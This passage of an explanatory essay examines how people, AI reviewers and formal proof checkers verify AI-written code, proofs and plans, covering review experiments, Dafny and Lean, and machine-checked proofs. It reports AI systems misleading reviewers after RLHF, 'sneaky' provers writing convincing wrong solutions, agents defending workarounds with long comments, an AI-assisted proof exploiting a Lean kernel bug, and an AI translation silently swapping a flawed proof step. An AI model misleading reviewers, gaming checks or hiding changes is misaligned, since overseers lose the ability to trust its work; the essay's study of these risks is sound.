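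The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct postconditions as correct, but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones as incorrect. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and those with more experience did no better. They took 97 seconds on average to accept an incorrect postcondition and 123 seconds to detect one.

The most deceptive example was a false postcondition for a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. It required the result to equal a sorted list of the numbers in the first list that also appear in the second. It also included a check for repeats, but in the result instead of in the first list. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the postcondition requires two 1s. Ninety percent of the programmers who saw this postcondition accepted it.

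At these rates, a reviewer's approval is weak evidence. Suppose 90 of every 100 postconditions are correct. A programmer would accept about 67 of the correct ones and 5 of the 10 wrong ones, so about 93 percent of the accepted statements would be correct, barely more than the 90 percent before the review. Four programmers judging independently would all accept only 7 percent of the wrong statements, but also only 30 percent of the correct ones. Discussion should recover many of the correct ones, because a reviewer who objects has to produce a counterexample. But all four would accept the mistake in the statement about the two lists about two-thirds of the time.

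Kaufman and Murali put a comment in plain English beside some of the postconditions, but even accurate comments did not significantly improve people's judgments. People who saw comments that left out part of the postcondition were less accurate than those who saw exact comments, and more confident than those who saw no comment. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with error messages. Programmers found AI-written versions of Python's error messages easier to read, but these versions did not reliably help them repair the code.

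Checking conditions one at a time might work better. When Kaufman and Murali asked ten more programmers to think aloud, the easier postconditions tended to be those they could compare with the function clause by clause. The programmers relied partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgments, and those 12 included 7 of the 11 wrong ones. Checking correctness conditions requires detailed comparisons and leaves less room for intuition. The participants also had no training in the method and no colleagues to argue with.

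Zhang and colleagues describe experiments by Saunders and others in 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges found some of the invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Cleanroom reviewers see the whole program, which should help, but the experiments suggest that dividing the conditions among strangers is risky.

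### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training can make a model's mistakes harder to notice. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for output that people rate highly, or that a program predicts they will. In the programming part of the study, the researchers rewarded a small model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. This reward stood in for human approval, because people in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by running a few simple tests.

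Ten students with Python experience then had up to ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. After the model's training, they approved its programs 14 percentage points more often, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct. They accepted 48 percent of the wrong programs, up from 30 percent. The programs had become less modular and harder to follow, so the students relied more on tests, and the wrong programs tended to pass the students' tests.

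The other part of the study is closer to reviewing arguments. A model answered questions about a long text and argued for each answer, and 35 people had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. After training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent with one reward and from 47 to 70 percent with another. The arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable.

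The models were small and the time limits short, so these percentages may not apply to current systems, but the direction of the change is still a problem for anyone who plans to rely on review. Cleanroom's rules offer some protection, because a team that rewrites any code it cannot easily verify would have rejected many of the tangled programs that misled the students. But a model trained on that team's approval might learn to write simple-looking code with a well-hidden fault. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on actual correctness misled people much less, which suggests rewarding models for writing correct code rather than for passing review.

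### Training that makes arguments easier to check

Rewarding a model only for correct final answers can also make its solutions harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model this way on school mathematics problems. It solved more problems, but its solutions became so strange that people given 45 seconds for each judged them more slowly and less accurately.

The researchers then trained two models against each other. A *prover* wrote solutions, and a much smaller *verifier* predicted whether they were correct. The prover earned rewards when the verifier accepted its solutions, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest sneaky solutions. Over several rounds, people became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the prover had been trained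 to convince the small verifier, not people. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, but that result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, and Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids the tax by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, turns the solution into a form that a weaker verifier can check.

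A software team could try the same division, with one model writing the code and another writing the intended functions. But intended functions derived from finished code may repeat its faults, and there is a limit to how much a translator can simplify the argument that tangled code is correct.

### Making a code agent fill in a form

A simpler approach is to prescribe the form of the argument. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) at Meta asked AI agents whether two proposed changes to a program would give the same test results. The agents could read all the code but could not run it. Some reasoned freely, while others had to complete a template by stating what each change does, how each test would run with it, and what follows. The researchers call the template method *semi-formal reasoning* because the template has the structure of a proof but the agents fill it in with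 ordinary language.

In one case, two changes appeared to produce the same two-digit year. An agent reasoning freely assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function. The agent with the template looked up the definition and found that the file defined its own `format`, which would fail when given a number.

On 170 pairs that the researchers had chosen to be difficult, the template raised accuracy from 78 to 89 percent and took almost three times as many steps. Most of the improvement, however, was on pairs that really were equivalent:

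| Kind of pair | Correct without the template | Correct with the template |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| Not equivalent | 78.6% | 82.9% |

The template mainly prevented false alarms. Agents using it still judged about 17 percent of the different pairs to be equivalent, compared with about 21 percent without it, and for a reviewer this mistake is more dangerous than a false alarm. Ugare and Chandra write that an agent using the template "cannot skip cases", but their own analysis lists mistakes of that kind. Agents sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it, guessed the behaviour of outside code from its name, or noticed a difference and dismissed it. Someone therefore still has to check the evidence that a completed form points to. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) proposes that software do part of this checking by extracting an agent's claims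 and comparing them with the code.

### AI systems as reviewers

If people cannot check every condition, other AI systems could. Sumner's project already did this in part. At least two AI reviewers examined each change and were told to assume that the code was wrong. They did not see the author's reasoning, so a persuasive argument could not mislead them. The original Zig program served as the specification. When agents began to defend workarounds with long comments, Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, because "the code is wrong". Mills had applied the same rule to programs that were hard to verify.

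By July, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the translation introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig program added a file to a list inside an assertion, a check that something is true. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler leaves out of the released program, so the file was never added. Anyone who read the Rust line as if it were Zig would have thought it was correct. Nineteen faults is few for a program of this size, but the project also had a test suite with more than a million checks, so the count does not show how good the reviews were.

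Controlled tests on short programs are encouraging. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six current models 424 correct and 612 faulty programs in Python and Java. The models accepted about 1 percent of the faulty programs. They rejected 3.7 percent of the correct ones when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9 percent when they also had to explain the fault and fix it. These two rejection rates are adjusted for errors in the benchmark, which labelled some faulty programs as correct. Farrag checked programs that the models had rejected and confirmed 39 more mislabelled ones, including some with integer overflows. At least one model had named the fault in 29 of these.

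Farrag was repeating *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), an earlier study in which older models rejected an average of 61 percent of the supposedly correct programs when they had to explain and fix. Scored the same way, the newer models rejected 20 percent. Models still differ widely in how often they reject correct work. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models on short hardware designs. According to Farrag's summary, all but one missed at most 3.5 percent of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct ones.

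Larger or less self-contained code is harder for models to review. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that none of five models found anything in 19 of 150 code samples. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) identifies four classes of security flaw that all three models tested consistently missed. Some of these flaws depended on facts that are not in the code, such as which data a company treats as internal. A good specification would include those facts.

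### Whether AI reviewers recognise a fluent but wrong proof

The models in these tests judged code without an accompanying argument that it was correct. Studies of mathematical proofs written in ordinary language show how AI systems deal with persuasive text. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models. The average grades it gave each model correlated closely with the experts' averages, at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. But an average can be accurate even if many individual grades are wrong, and the researchers advise using the grader alongside people.

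Single grades are less reliable when the proof is bad. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), an AI grader without a reference solution or marking scheme overrated poor proofs by an average of 1.7 points out of 7. In 80 percent of the 20 largest disagreements, the proof was well presented but had fundamental logical errors. An AI reviewer of correctness arguments could make the same mistake. Correctness conditions might reduce this risk because, like a marking scheme, they give the reviewer something specific to check each step against.

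### Whether AI reviewers miss what the author missed

If the reviewer is the same model as the author, or a similar one, it may share the assumption that caused a mistake in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without an outside specification, an AI reviewer can only compare the code with itself. Cleanroom supplies one at the top level. But if the AI system also wrote the lower-level intended functions, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

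Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how much reviewers' findings overlap. The test material was 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts with 150 planted errors, all written by one of Anthropic's Claude models. Two separate reviews by that model together found 43 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 57 percent.

This does not prove that variety helped, because GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Alone, they found 37 and 43 percent of the errors, and together they found 57 percent, but they would have found 64 percent if their misses had been independent. The study was also small, and it used keyword matching to decide which errors counted as found.

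On the code alone, Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session scored slightly higher than the other models. But Claude had planted the errors deliberately rather than making them without noticing, so Song's results show how far reviewers overlap with each other, but not whether a reviewer shares the author's blind spots. The same problem affects any test with planted faults.

Despite this uncertainty, it would make sense to have AI reviewers from different developers check every condition. People could then concentrate on the specification, the upper levels and the conditions that an AI reviewer rejects. If the AI reviewers wrongly rejected 3.7 percent of Bun's 178,500 conditions, people would have to review about 6,600 false alarms. At 133.5 seconds each, this would take four reviewers just under 1,000 person-hours, compared with 26,500 for checking every condition, but they would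 never see the wrong arguments that every AI reviewer accepted.

The missing trial could measure how many of those there are. Researchers could adapt the design of *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), which inserted errors into correct proofs so that each proof should lose a known number of marks, then tested whether graders noticed. But inserted errors may be too easy to find, and *RTLReviewBench* found that artificial faults hid some of the reviewers' weaknesses. A better test would collect programs that AI systems got wrong without any errors being inserted, along with the systems' arguments that the programs were correct, and count how many of those arguments human and AI reviewers accept.

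## Having a computer check the argument

People and AI systems can accept a wrong argument because it reads well. A program that checks formal proofs avoids this because it only tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If it accepts a proof, nobody has to read it, however long it is. But people still have to decide whether the proved statement is the right one and whether they can rely on the checking program.

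### What the author writes and what the computer does

Dafny is a programming language with a *program verifier*, a tool that does most of the proving itself. The programmer writes the code and the conditions that must hold before and after it runs. Dafny turns these into logical formulas, and an automatic solver called Z3 tries to prove them. If the solver fails, either the program is wrong or the solver needs a hint, and it can be hard to tell which. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes such solvers as black boxes that handle only some kinds of problem.

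Lean is a *proof assistant*, which leaves more of the proving to the author. The author states a theorem about mathematics or about a program, then writes a proof as a series of commands. Lean expands the commands into elementary steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. If a proof fails, the author can see which step failed and what remains to be proved.

Writing a proof that a computer can check used to take a huge amount of work. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, at 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

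The earlier loop that keeps subtracting 2 looks like this in Dafny. The `%` sign gives the remainder after division, so `x0 % 2` is 1 if x0 is odd and 0 if it is even.

```
method Reduce(x0: int) returns (x: int)
  requires x0 >= 0
  ensures x == x0 % 2
{
  x := x0;
  while x > 1
    invariant x >= 0 && x % 2 == x0 % 2
    decreases x
  { x := x - 2; }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification. The `invariant` line repeats the invariant from the earlier Hoare-style proof, and the `decreases` line gives a *termination measure*, a quantity that falls in every round but cannot fall forever. The solver now has to prove what a person proved before: that the invariant is true at the start, each round keeps it true, the right result follows when the loop stops, and x is a termination measure. With the faulty guard `x > 0`, the last round breaks the invariant, so Dafny rejects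 the program.

Dafny can also reject a correct program. If the author leaves out the second half of the invariant, the solver can still show that x ends as 0 or 1, but it cannot prove the result because no fact connects x to x0.

A weak specification is more dangerous, because it lets a wrong program pass. If the `ensures` line required only that x end as 0 or 1, the programmer could replace the loop with `x := 0`. Dafny would accept this, although the answer is wrong for every odd number.

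In Lean, the author could write the loop as a function that calls itself, and state the theorem that its result always equals x0 % 2. The proof shows that this holds for 0 and 1, and that if it holds for x - 2, it also holds for x.

### Faults in the checker

Anyone who relies on Dafny has to trust its translation into formulas, the solver, and the compiler that produces the final program. Lean requires trusting less code, because a fault outside its kernel should not make Lean accept a false proof. However, the kernel itself has had faults.

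In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Kumar had produced the proof with AI assistance, and it exploited a missing check in the kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). It also passed nanoda, a checker that someone else had written in a different language. Kumar's copy of nanoda was a week old and had an unrelated fault that its developers had already fixed. Lean's developers posted a fix for the kernel within an hour of receiving a bug report.

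Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in security had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, a separate checker, caught all of them. Separate checkers therefore seem to help, but an author who is looking for weaknesses can combine two unrelated ones, which would almost never happen by accident.

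Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proofs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Anthropic's Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. A fault in the compiler could still undermine con-leche, so the developers also made con-ron, a version in another language.

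The supervisor was Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he reports that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean unless someone had asked it to. That is reassuring, though a successful attempt might be hard to notice.

### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had worked on it with Claude. The proof was a Lean library of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. One person would need almost nine working years to read it at 18 lines a minute, the rate assumed earlier for a fast Cleanroom reviewer.

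Lean's users certified it the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that they checked:

- **The statement is right.** It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
- **The library compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- **The library proves that statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical. Otherwise, something in the 17 million lines might have given the same name to an easier theorem.
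- **The proof is valid.** Several checkers accepted an exported copy, which any malicious code in the original files could not affect.

The statement is short. For every complex number s, if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of -2, -4, -6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Its meaning depends on how Mathlib defines the zeta function, so people had to check that definition too. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added these definitions and the statement. Both were in Mathlib well before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody had chosen them to make this proof easier.

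The checking was fast. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and con-leche just over three minutes on 64. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The copies of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean did not support one of the definitions in the proof, so Sutherland had to use a newer con-leche.

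On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed all six checkers tried on it. The theorem statements had not changed, so nobody had to examine them again.

Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before they understood why. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with three AI systems, was 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. De Millo and colleagues had argued in 1979 that a long, dull proof would never get enough readers for anyone to trust it. The computer-checked proof did not need readers, so people spent their effort on the statement and the checkers instead.

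Other statements are much harder to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It applies to all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. An accidentally false statement like this causes little harm, because nobody can prove it. A statement that is accidentally too weak is worse, because it may be easy to prove.

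The same post discusses a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions to understand the theorem's statement. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

### How well AI writes verified programs

Researchers have built several collections of programming tasks to measure how well AI models can write code and prove it correct. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust, and models had to write both the code and the proof. VERINA has 189 Lean tasks and scores code, specifications and proofs separately. *VeriContest* (2026) has 1,006 problems from programming competitions, and in its hardest test a model must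 produce all three from an English description. *P³* (2026) and *AxDafny* (2026) tested newer AI agents on existing collections.

| Test | Tasks | What the AI had to write | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, Dafny | 2,334 | Code and proof | 82% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, Verus | 2,166 | Code and proof | 44% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, Lean | 2,361 | Code and proof | 27% |
| Ye and colleagues, Lean | 189 | Proof, in one attempt | 4.9% |
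| *P³*, on VERINA | 189 | Code and proof | 72–75% |
| *AxDafny*, on DafnyBench | 782 | Proof hints for existing programs | 92.7% |
| *VeriContest*, Verus | 1,006 | Specification, code and proof | 6.8% |

The first three rows count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, usually with five attempts each. The best single models solved 67.5 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 30.9 percent in Verus and 17.9 percent in Lean. Dafny has an advantage partly because its ordinary integers have no upper or lower limit, whereas in Verus the author also has to prove that machine integers do not overflow.

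Scores on VERINA rose from 4.9 to over 70 percent partly because models improved and partly because the test conditions changed. The *P³* agents could revise their code and proofs after each error message. Even in 2025, Ye and colleagues reached 20.1 percent by allowing 64 rounds of corrections.

On the VeriContest benchmark, the best model wrote correct code for 97.5 percent of the problems, adequate specifications for 57.2 percent and valid proofs for 13.8 percent. C programs, which rely heavily on pointers, are also hard to verify. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) reports that 31.4 percent of AI-written C functions passed a verifier, and 24.6 percent did when the model started from an English description.

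These figures come from models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, or older ones. An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may do much better, so proofs may soon stop being the main obstacle. A stronger prover doesn't solve the problem of writing good specifications, since it can just as easily prove that a program meets a useless one.

### Proofs of the wrong thing

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, show that a high verification rate can mean little. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method of writing programs in Dafny and then translating them into Python. On a collection of simple Python tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line, and only 1.9 percent had one that referred to a separately defined specification.

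The method's instructions supplied the expected results as examples, which Dafny assumes to be right during verification and tests only when the program runs. For most of the programs, Dafny had therefore proved properties such as termination, but not that the answers were right. Vempaty and colleagues warn that their 1.9 percent is not a count of meaningful proofs, since a programmer can write a good condition directly in the `ensures` line, but the 94.7 percent is harder to discount.

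A program can also refer to a specification that is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification, named `MaxCorrect`, requires only that the result not be negative, so a function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets it. Their own system required every verified program to refer to a separate specification, yet 11.5 percent of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust tasks and 14.8 percent on another. The researchers do not attribute every failure to a bad specification.

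Bursuc and colleagues found the same problem when they inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand. About 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations from another language, so roughly a quarter of these solutions solved the wrong problem.

Some requirements are missing from specifications because nobody thinks of them as part of correctness. On one set of 100 competition problems, *AxDafny*'s agent produced 52 verified programs, but only six passed the competition's own tests. Of the rest, 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. None failed by giving a wrong answer. The programs met their specifications, but the specifications did not limit running time.

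### Why software is harder to specify than a theorem

The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, and mathematicians agree on what it means. A typical specification in VERINA has 4 lines for 9 lines of code. The ratio of specification to code might be lower for a large program whose users care only about its overall behaviour, but a system with thousands of functions would still have a long specification.

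People also disagree about what software should do. The online shop's managers may argue about whether the £50 minimum for free delivery applies before or after discounts, and may change their decision next month. A mistake in the shop's definition of an order total is also more likely to go unnoticed than one in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, because Mathlib's definition has many users and perhaps three people will ever read the shop's.

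Reading the specification is not a reliable safeguard either. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers recognised only 49 percent of the incorrect postconditions (called `ensures` lines in Dafny). A computer can remove the need to read the proof, but people still have to read the specification.

Software also depends on things outside the proof, such as networks, disks, operating systems and compilers. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together over a network. Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong results. Most occurred where verified code interacted with unverified code, for example because the proof assumed something about the network or file system that was not always true. They found no mistakes in the verified protocols.

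The study supports verification as much as it counts against it, since the proofs seem to have worked for the parts they covered. It is old, but Lean's new checkers can still fail in the parts that proofs don't cover. Con-leche has a proof, for example, but its developers still worry about the compiler that turns it into a running program.

A team can use tests to look for faults of this kind. According to Lean's website, Amazon's engineers wrote a Lean model of Cedar, a language for deciding who may access what, and proved properties of the model. The production code is separate, so they run both on the same inputs and compare the results. The proofs cover every input to the model, but confidence that the production code matches the model depends on how good the tests are. Statistical usage testing would complement this well, because it runs the whole system in an environment similar to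 its real one.

### Testing a specification

The simplest way to find a weak specification is to give it wrong results and see whether it rejects them. One of VERINA's tasks is to remove the element at a given position from a list. If the list is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the position is 2, counting from 0, the right result is 1, 2, 4, 5. Ye and colleagues also supply three wrong results:

| Wrong result | What a specification that accepts it has left out |
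|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | The list must get shorter by exactly one |
| 2, 2, 4, 5 | Elements before the removed one must stay the same |
| 1, 2, 4, 4 | Elements after it must each move one place |

A typical VERINA task has 5 right results and 12 wrong ones. *VeriContest* automates the check by compiling a postcondition into a program and running it on both right and wrong results. The online shop could test its specification the same way. If the specification requires only that the delivery charge be £0 or £4, it will accept a £4 charge on a £50 order, and this single test reveals the gap. But someone has to know that £4 is wrong, so the test won't reveal a misunderstanding that the testers share.

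Another way to check a specification is to look for a trivial program that satisfies it, like the one that filled a magic square with zeros. AI could make this routine. Bursuc and colleagues noticed that when a Dafny specification was weak, the models correctly gave a trivial solution. A team could therefore ask an AI system for the simplest program that satisfies a specification, and read the result. It is much easier to notice that a delivery program charges everyone nothing than to find the same mistake in a page of logic.

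*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares each AI-written specification with a hidden one. A model succeeds on this part of the 161 Lean problems only if its specification matches. If the hidden specification is wrong, a correct one would fail. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of CLEVER, found errors in the collection and corrected them in a separate copy. A company has no hidden specification to compare with, but two people or AI systems could each write one from the same request. If a computer cannot prove the two equivalent, the request may have been ambiguous.

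Turning English into a formal statement is hard for more basic reasons. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. The result is about all possible texts, and most requests are simpler, so AI may still translate most of them correctly. Even so, the result means that every translation needs some other check.

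Bastounis and colleagues also examine a machine-checked proof that OpenAI released in September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They find that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof that came with it. When an AI system translates a flawed argument into Lean, it can replace the flawed step with one that works and not flag the change. The resulting Lean proof still shows that the theorem is true, provided that the theorem is stated correctly, but it does not show that the written argument is sound.

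### Plans and research reports

Much of what people ask AI systems to write has no formal specification. A plan or a research report cannot be correct in the sense that a sorting program can, but parts of it may still have to meet conditions that a computer can check.

Suppose the online shop asks an AI system for a plan to move its stock to a new warehouse. For each step, the system could write what must be true before it begins and what will be true when it ends, much like an intended function. A program could then check that earlier steps bring about everything a later step needs, that no lorry is in two places at once, and that the total cost is correct. For example, if the shop has 600 pallets, and three lorries that each carry 20 pallets and make six trips a day, the lorries can move only 360 pallets a day. The program would therefore reject a plan to move everything on Saturday, and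 nobody would have to judge how convincing the plan sounds.

However, the figure of six trips a day is a forecast, because the plan doesn't determine the traffic the way a program's text determines what the program does. Somebody who knows the road has to judge the estimate, and the managers have to decide whether a weekend without deliveries is acceptable. Listing such assumptions separately in the plan would help reviewers focus on them and help the shop notice early if one turned out to be wrong.

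A program can check that a research report's quotations appear in their sources, that its analysis code produces the published figures, and that its arithmetic is right. It could recalculate the share of faults that NASA's first Cleanroom team removed before testing, but it would need more information to detect that one of the counts was projected from a sample. Whether to count design faults the same as code faults is a matter of judgement.

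The hardest part to check is whether a conclusion goes further than its evidence, which can happen even with formal proofs. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of them came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of those did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper announced a proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code was only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw that the code had been checked could easily have assumed that it covered the paper's main result.

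Mathematicians could find this gap by comparing two exact statements. An ordinary report rarely contains even one exact statement, so its reviewers have to compare the conclusion with the evidence themselves and ask what evidence is missing. A program could recalculate the average defect density of the Cleanroom projects that Linger listed, but it could not find out whether Linger had left out any that failed.
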